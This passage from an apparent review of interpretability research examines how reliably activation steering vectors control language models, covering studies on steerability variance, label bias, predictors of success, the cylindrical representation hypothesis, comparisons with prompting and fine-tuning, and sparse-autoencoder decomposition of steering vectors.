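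The circles seem to fit both parts of the definition. Mistral 7B uses the angle to determine the day, so making the vector longer doesn't change the day. In GPT-2, the main axis of variation within each group measures intensity, so the whole shape is more like a cone than a circle. Each day is then a ray from the centre, and a researcher who needs only one day can treat its ray as an ordinary direction. Refusal cones also fit, because they consist of sums and multiples of a few directions.

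The evidence is stronger for one continuous feature representing the days of the week than for seven separate ones. Olah proposed that finding "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would favour a single multi-dimensional feature. Tests of Mistral 7B with "very early" and "very late" phrases gave nearly that result.

But the reply doesn't make steering with a fixed vector work on a circle. The plane contains every straight line between its points, but the model's activations for days occupy only part of it. So although addition can describe how the model combines the day with other features, adding a vector to change the day still produces an activation that doesn't represent any day.

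It also doesn't cover features that no linear probe can read from the subspace. The colour of an Othello disc is the product of ownership and turn, so a plane that contains both has no direction for colour. Olah considered adding a third condition, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity, but he wasn't sure it belonged in the definition.

Lying in a linear subspace is also a weak requirement unless the subspace is small. Any seven points lie in a subspace of at most seven dimensions, so the average activations for the seven days of the week would meet the requirement even if they were random. Meeting it is informative only if the subspace has fewer dimensions than arbitrary points would need, as a plane does for seven days or twelve months. If the curves Wurgaft and colleagues describe bend through many more dimensions, calling them "linear but multi-dimensional" is correspondingly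 less informative.

The layered code is a clearer exception because it breaks the rule that scaling changes only intensity. In the example with h = 10a + b, adding 2 changes the second token from −1 to +1, whatever the first token is. Adding 20, the same vector at ten times the strength, changes the first token instead. A researcher who increased the strength to get a stronger effect would edit the wrong token.

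## How well steering works when it is tested

If one direction represents a behaviour and later layers always use it in the same way, adding one vector should make the model more likely to show that behaviour on every prompt. When this fails on some prompts, the behaviour may have no single direction, the researcher may have estimated the direction badly, or later layers may respond to the same change differently in different contexts. Only the first explanation contradicts the linear representation hypothesis.

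### Prompts that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering on each prompt separately. They used 40 sets of two-option questions about traits such as sycophancy and willingness to accept correction, with one option in each question matching the trait. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat with the difference in means at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a line to the log-odds of the matching option against steering strength and called its slope steerability. A negative slope means that steering towards the trait made the model less likely to choose the matching option.

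The slopes varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes, which earlier studies had missed because they reported only averages.

Some of this variation came from how the options were labelled. The matching option was A as often as B, but many vectors worked better when that option had a particular letter, and which letter worked better differed between datasets. In datasets with "Yes" and "No" answers, steering towards "Yes" was usually easier.

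At the last layer, a fixed vector shifts the log-odds of A over B equally for every prompt, so one that helps when A is the matching option must backfire when B is. A vector added at a middle layer can favour the matching option under either letter, but only if later layers combine it with information about what each letter stands for. Suppose that this combination adds 0.2 to the slope, and that the vector also has a plain preference for A worth 0.5:

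| Matching option | Effect through meaning | Effect through the letter | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The average slope is 0.2, which suggests that the vector works, but it has the opposite of the intended effect on half the questions. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters in their training data, which should cancel any direct "A minus B" component in the difference in means. Later layers can still turn what remains into a preference for one letter. The bias is therefore mainly evidence of a problem in going from reading a concept in the activations to controlling the model's behavior.

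Label bias explained much of the variance in some datasets and little in others. Some traits hardly responded to steering. Tan and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because the data were poor, the trait was really several traits, or the model didn't represent the trait linearly.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with steering meant to correct faulty reasoning. Tests on rules the model already applied correctly showed that the steering often gave the model a general preference for one label instead of repairing its reasoning.

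### New prompts and new formats

Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, then applied vectors computed without those instructions. Datasets that were easy to steer in the original setting usually stayed easy, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, although steering was weaker on average. Vectors tended to transfer better between settings in which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a drawback because people usually steer a model to make it do something it wouldn't otherwise do.

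Tan and colleagues argue that whether steering transfers to different prompts is a stronger test of the linear representation hypothesis than whether it works on familiar ones, which requires only local linearity. Good transfer supports a shared direction, but poor transfer doesn't rule one out, because later layers may just use the direction differently.

Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. *SteeringControl* (2025) compared five steering methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found instead that success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour. Poor combinations also severely changed other behaviours. Tan and colleagues used only one method, so they couldn't have seen how success varies between methods.

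Changing the format of the examples can change the estimated direction almost completely. *Causality ≠ Invariance* studied function vectors, which capture a task that a model has picked up from examples in its prompt. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Vectors built from attention heads that represent the concept consistently across formats were more stable. The model therefore has information common to both formats, but not in the components that are best at driving the task in one format.

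### What predicts success

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the training activations that predict which traits a vector can steer. In tests of Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of the same kind, he found that steering was more reliable when the differences between matching and non-matching activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were further apart along the steering vector.

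Braun also computed vectors for each trait from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. This is possible if they share a useful component. For instance, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, but they have the same effect if later layers respond only to the first entry.

Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates a non-linear representation. A curved or multi-dimensional feature would produce low agreement among the differences, but so would a linear feature if the examples varied in many other ways. In that second case, the direction would be poorly estimated.

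Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested such measures more widely, on six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and 38 datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

‖μ‖² / (total variance of class 1 + total variance of class 2)

where μ is the difference in means and the total variance of a class is the sum of the variances of all the activation entries. Alignment is the average cosine similarity between μ and the individual differences. Manifold capacity measures how easily a flat boundary separates the two classes after random projection to fewer dimensions, and intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the differences occupy. The table shows how each measure correlated with steerability:

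| Measure | Range across the six models | All models, controlling for dataset | All models, controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Across the pooled data from all six models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, accounting for about 58% of the variance. Bhattarai and Alhanai call it the best predictor, but by rank correlation, alignment did slightly better in every model.

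Alignment is also safer evidence than the signal-to-noise ratio, because it doesn't depend on the length of μ. Steerability is the slope per multiple of the steering vector, so a longer vector tends to produce a steeper slope regardless of what it represents, unless researchers first rescale the vectors to equal length. The signal-to-noise ratio has the squared length of μ in its numerator, so some of its correlation with steerability could come from length alone.

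A researcher can compute both measures before steering anything, so they could plausibly serve as a screening test that takes little compute. The results cover only the difference in means and multiple-choice questions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites *What Can We Actually Steer?* as a case where separation did not consistently predict success, which is a reason not to rely too much on these results.

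### How examples contaminate the direction

To find out why separation predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction:

x = αv₀ + β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + …

Here v₀ represents the feature of interest, whose strength α follows a different distribution in each class. The other vectors represent unrelated features. In each example, k of these features are active with random strengths, and their vectors overlap by at most ε. Bhattarai and Alhanai computed the difference in means and its cosine similarity with v₀.

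The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with this cosine similarity, −0.33 with the number of active features, and −0.01 with the maximum overlap. They conclude that separation predicts steering because it reflects how well the difference in means has recovered the true direction. It seems to matter little how tightly the features are packed.

The arithmetic of averaging explains most of this. Suppose that the classes differ by 1 in the average strength of v₀, that 50 unrelated features are active in each example with mean 0 and variance 1, and that all the vectors are nearly orthogonal unit vectors. With n examples per class, the unrelated features don't quite average out. They leave a random vector in the difference in means with a squared length of about 2 × 50/n, so the cosine similarity with v₀ is about

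1 / √(1 + 100/n)

The cosine similarity is 0.58 with 50 examples per class, 0.91 with 500 and 0.99 with 5,000. For a fixed n, it and the signal-to-noise ratio both rise as the squared difference in the feature's strength grows relative to k, so a strong correlation between them is almost inevitable in this set-up. The experiment also assumes linear representation, so it can't test that hypothesis. It does show that steering can be unreliable even when the hypothesis is true, because the estimated direction is bad.

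The experiment leaves out systematic contamination from other features, such as informality, that differ on average between the two sets. Adding more examples doesn't remove this contamination, and the measures above can't detect it and may even improve because of it. In the artificial case, if one unrelated feature is also stronger by 1 in the first class, then with many examples the signal-to-noise ratio doubles while the cosine similarity with v₀ falls to 0.71. A high ratio shows that the two sets differ clearly, but not that they differ only in the intended property.

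In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute unreliable steering to irrelevant features that diverse training data introduce into the vectors. They propose removing these features with sparse autoencoders, but this only helps if someone can tell which of the autoencoder's latents are irrelevant.

### The cylindrical hypothesis

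Gao and colleagues argue that better estimates won't make steering fully predictable. Their Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis keeps the idea that concepts correspond to fixed directions. It drops the requirement that concepts that can vary independently have orthogonal directions under some causal inner product, because that is impossible when there are more concepts than dimensions.

The axis comes first. Let r be the activation for a prompt and r_c an activation that would produce a fluent answer expressing the target concept. The difference between them, v_d = r_c − r, is the ideal steering vector for that prompt, and the cylinder's axis runs along it. The difference is a sum of contributions from the target concept and from other concepts that change with it. For example, with two other concepts:

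(2, 2, 0) + (1, −1, 1) + (1, −1, −1) = (4, 0, 0)

The first vector is the target concept's contribution. Each contribution has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts, (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), sum to zero, as they must for any vectors that add up to the axis.

The normal plane is at right angles to the axis. Real activations have thousands of perpendicular dimensions, so Gao and colleagues keep two: the target concept's perpendicular part and the main direction of variation among the others.

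A steering vector estimated from other prompts will usually point slightly off the axis, and under the hypothesis, the effect of this error depends on its direction. The vectors (4, 1, 0) and (4, −1, 0) make the same angle with the axis, but the first tilts towards the target concept's perpendicular part and the second tilts away from it. Directions like the first form the sensitive sector, where the concept should appear at lower steering strength. Outside this sector, the concept should appear at higher strength or not at all.

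Gao and colleagues offer a proof that nobody can determine the sensitive sector from the axis and the steering vector alone, but its main step has a gap. They compare the target concept's pull with the combined pull of the other concepts and assume that either can be larger. But the two are always equal and opposite, because the perpendicular parts cancel. In the example, the deviation (1, 0) has a dot product of 2 with the target's part and −2 with the sum of the others. The sensitive sector is then the half of the plane on the target's side. If concepts have fixed directions, as the hypothesis assumes, two prompts with the same axis should share that half for a given concept, unless the concept's own contribution changes sign. Someone who knew the concept's direction could therefore predict the sector.

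### Does the cylinder predict anything?

To look for cylinders, Gao and colleagues optimised steering vectors of different lengths for individual prompts, using 100 concepts. They took the main direction of variation among these vectors as the axis and the next two directions as the plane. In Gemma-2B-IT, these three directions accounted for 95% of the variance. They then measured the loss at points throughout the cylinder. The loss is low when the model is likely to produce the target answer.

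| Gemma-2B-IT, layer 9 | Optimised directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 38.72 | 39.80 |
| Range of loss along the axis | 6.05 | 1.59 |
| Range of loss around the plane | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The loss varies more around the plane than it does for random directions, but it varies about twelve times as much along the axis, so the sectors have a small effect on average. The control is also weak, because directions found by optimising the loss should affect it more than random ones under almost any theory.

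In another test, they gradually removed the part of the steering vector perpendicular to each prompt's own axis. The more of this part they left in, the lower the steering strength at which the concept appeared and the text broke down. The hypothesis predicts this trade-off, but removing part of a vector also shortens it, and a shorter vector should produce less of the concept and less breakdown at the same strength.

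The test on single prompts compared pairs of prompts for the same concept. If the axis determined the outcome, prompts with similar axes should need similar steering strengths before the concept appears. The correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. Gao and colleagues count this as support for their claim that the sector can't be predicted. But a near-zero correlation also fits noisy measurements, or any theory in which later layers respond differently to each prompt.

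The cylindrical hypothesis does not predict which prompts will respond to steering. Gao (2026) says in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, a set of slides on the work, that trends over many prompts are more reliable than single outcomes, which are not reliable. This agrees with the finding that alignment and separation predict how well whole datasets respond. The hypothesis is compatible with linear representation, but it gives a reason to doubt the use of one estimated vector for every prompt. It hasn't yet been shown to explain the failures better than a plain dependence on context.

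### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Most of these studies compare steered models with unsteered ones. AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with other methods on Gemma 2 models. It tests how well a method can detect a concept in a text, and how well it can make the model work a concept into its answer to an ordinary instruction. For example, the model might have to bring the syntax of C and C++ into its advice on crossword puzzles.

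For the steering task, GPT-4o rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

which is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. A helpful answer that never mentions the concept therefore scores no better than gibberish full of it.

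Prompting did best on the steering task, followed by fine-tuning, and adding a difference in means came well behind both. On detection, simple methods such as the difference in means were among the best. Autoencoder features were uncompetitive on both tasks. A direction that detects a concept well clearly carries information about it, which suggests that the weak steering results come from the difficulty of using a direction to control the model, rather than from a lack of linear representation. Developers also train these models to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage that is little evidence of how the models represent concepts.

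Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to autoencoders because it relied on language models' existing descriptions of the latents and, by their account, used one steering strength for all latents. They instead matched latents to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent matched a tag such as "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely elsewhere. They also dropped latents with little effect on the output, using a score from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), and chose a strength for each remaining pair of latent and tag.

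To steer, they set the latent to a fixed value a and left the rest of the activation alone. If the latent's current value is z and its dictionary vector is d, this changes the activation to

h + (a − z)d

so it is ordinary steering along one direction, with less added when the latent is already active. With these changes, autoencoder steering came close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the weights, but stayed below prompting.

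This correction shows that some latents steer well, but Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches at a time, so a dictionary may still lack a good latent for the concept a user has in mind. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a researcher looking for an honesty latent may not find one.

Fixed strength also accounts for some of the gap between steering and fine-tuning. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep a fixed direction d at each layer but let the activation set the strength:

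h + (c·h + b)d

They learn c and b from ten example answers per task. On 11 tasks and four models, this method beat fixed-strength steering in nearly every case and matched or exceeded two fine-tuning methods, including LoRA. They limited the fine-tuning methods to the smallest possible additions and gave them the same ten answers, so the comparison favours steering more than a comparison with typical fine-tuning would.

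When the steering strength was learned, Hsu and colleagues could steer on several tasks even with a random direction at each layer, although directions from probes generally worked better. The learned strengths differ at every layer and token, so training has many ways to influence the output whatever the direction represents. Fine-tuning found directions that steered well but detected the concepts only slightly better than random directions did. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents the concept it is named after.

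### Do steering vectors contain the matching features?

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether a steering vector for a concept represents that concept. If it does, breaking the vector down into autoencoder latents should turn up the latent for the same concept. Shukla tried this with 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT.

The matching latent was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, or about four in 950. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance after correction for multiple tests. Vectors computed directly from activations aligned with some latents, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour and were almost orthogonal to the latents for their concepts.

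Shukla presents this as a test of the linear representation hypothesis, but the prediction also assumes that the steering vector isolates the concept, that the dictionary contains a correctly labelled latent for it, and that the decomposition works on steering vectors. If any of these assumptions is false, the result could occur even if the hypothesis is true.

*Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?* gives two good reasons to doubt a sparse autoencoder's decomposition of a steering vector. First, steering vectors lie outside the range of inputs that autoencoders are trained on. A difference in means, for example, lacks the large constant offset that ordinary activations share, and the autoencoder's thresholds are set for activations with that offset. Second, steering vectors can point away from a feature, but an autoencoder's latents can't be negative.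 If a vector adds joy and subtracts sadness, the autoencoder can't directly represent the subtraction.

Other ways of using autoencoders have found matching features. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* describes a method that searches for a small set of latents whose sum has the same effect on the model as the steering vector, which gives cleaner results. A forum post, *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, reports finding several abstract refusal features in vectors for Phi-3 Mini and steering with combinations of them. Single latents from the sycophancy vectors were most active on the correct answer to 56.1% of MMLU questions. Guessing would give 25%, and the model itself scored 68.8%.

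Running the steered activation, rather than the vector alone, through the autoencoder avoids the problem of unusual inputs. In one example from *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025), steering towards "service" raised the share of service-related latents from 4.41% to 15.91%, but the text hardly changed. This is the reverse of Shukla's result, although it is a single case and a language model judged which latents were relevant.

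The steering vectors are also part of the problem. Latents for formatting and syntax would be expected if the examples with a concept also differ in layout from those without it, and separation measures miss this kind of systematic contamination. Gradient-trained vectors differ because training rewards them only for changing the output, so they need not use the direction that the model itself uses for the concept.

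Two other studies found the same difference between what a vector controls and what it represents, without using autoencoders. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports that some function vectors steered with over 90% accuracy, although several kinds of decoder, including non-linear probes, couldn't read the answer from them. Multiplying these vectors by the unembedding matrix gave incoherent lists of tokens. The vectors seem to affect what later layers compute without containing the result.

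*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* found a subspace in three models that seemed to represent "arithmetic truth", because changing it could turn wrong predictions into right ones. On new examples, a probe on this subspace predicted the model's own answer perfectly but predicted whether the arithmetic was correct no better than chance. The intervention had worked by changing the model's answer directly.

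Shukla's result therefore counts most heavily against inferring what a vector represents from what it does. It also counts against vectors built from poorly matched examples, and it may partly reflect the limits of autoencoders. It is weak evidence about whether the concepts have directions, since a direction could exist even if neither the steering method nor the autoencoder found it. To help separate these explanations, researchers could run a positive control: take a latent already known to steer towards a concept, mix its vector with the kind of contamination found in real examples, and check how often the test still recovers the latent.
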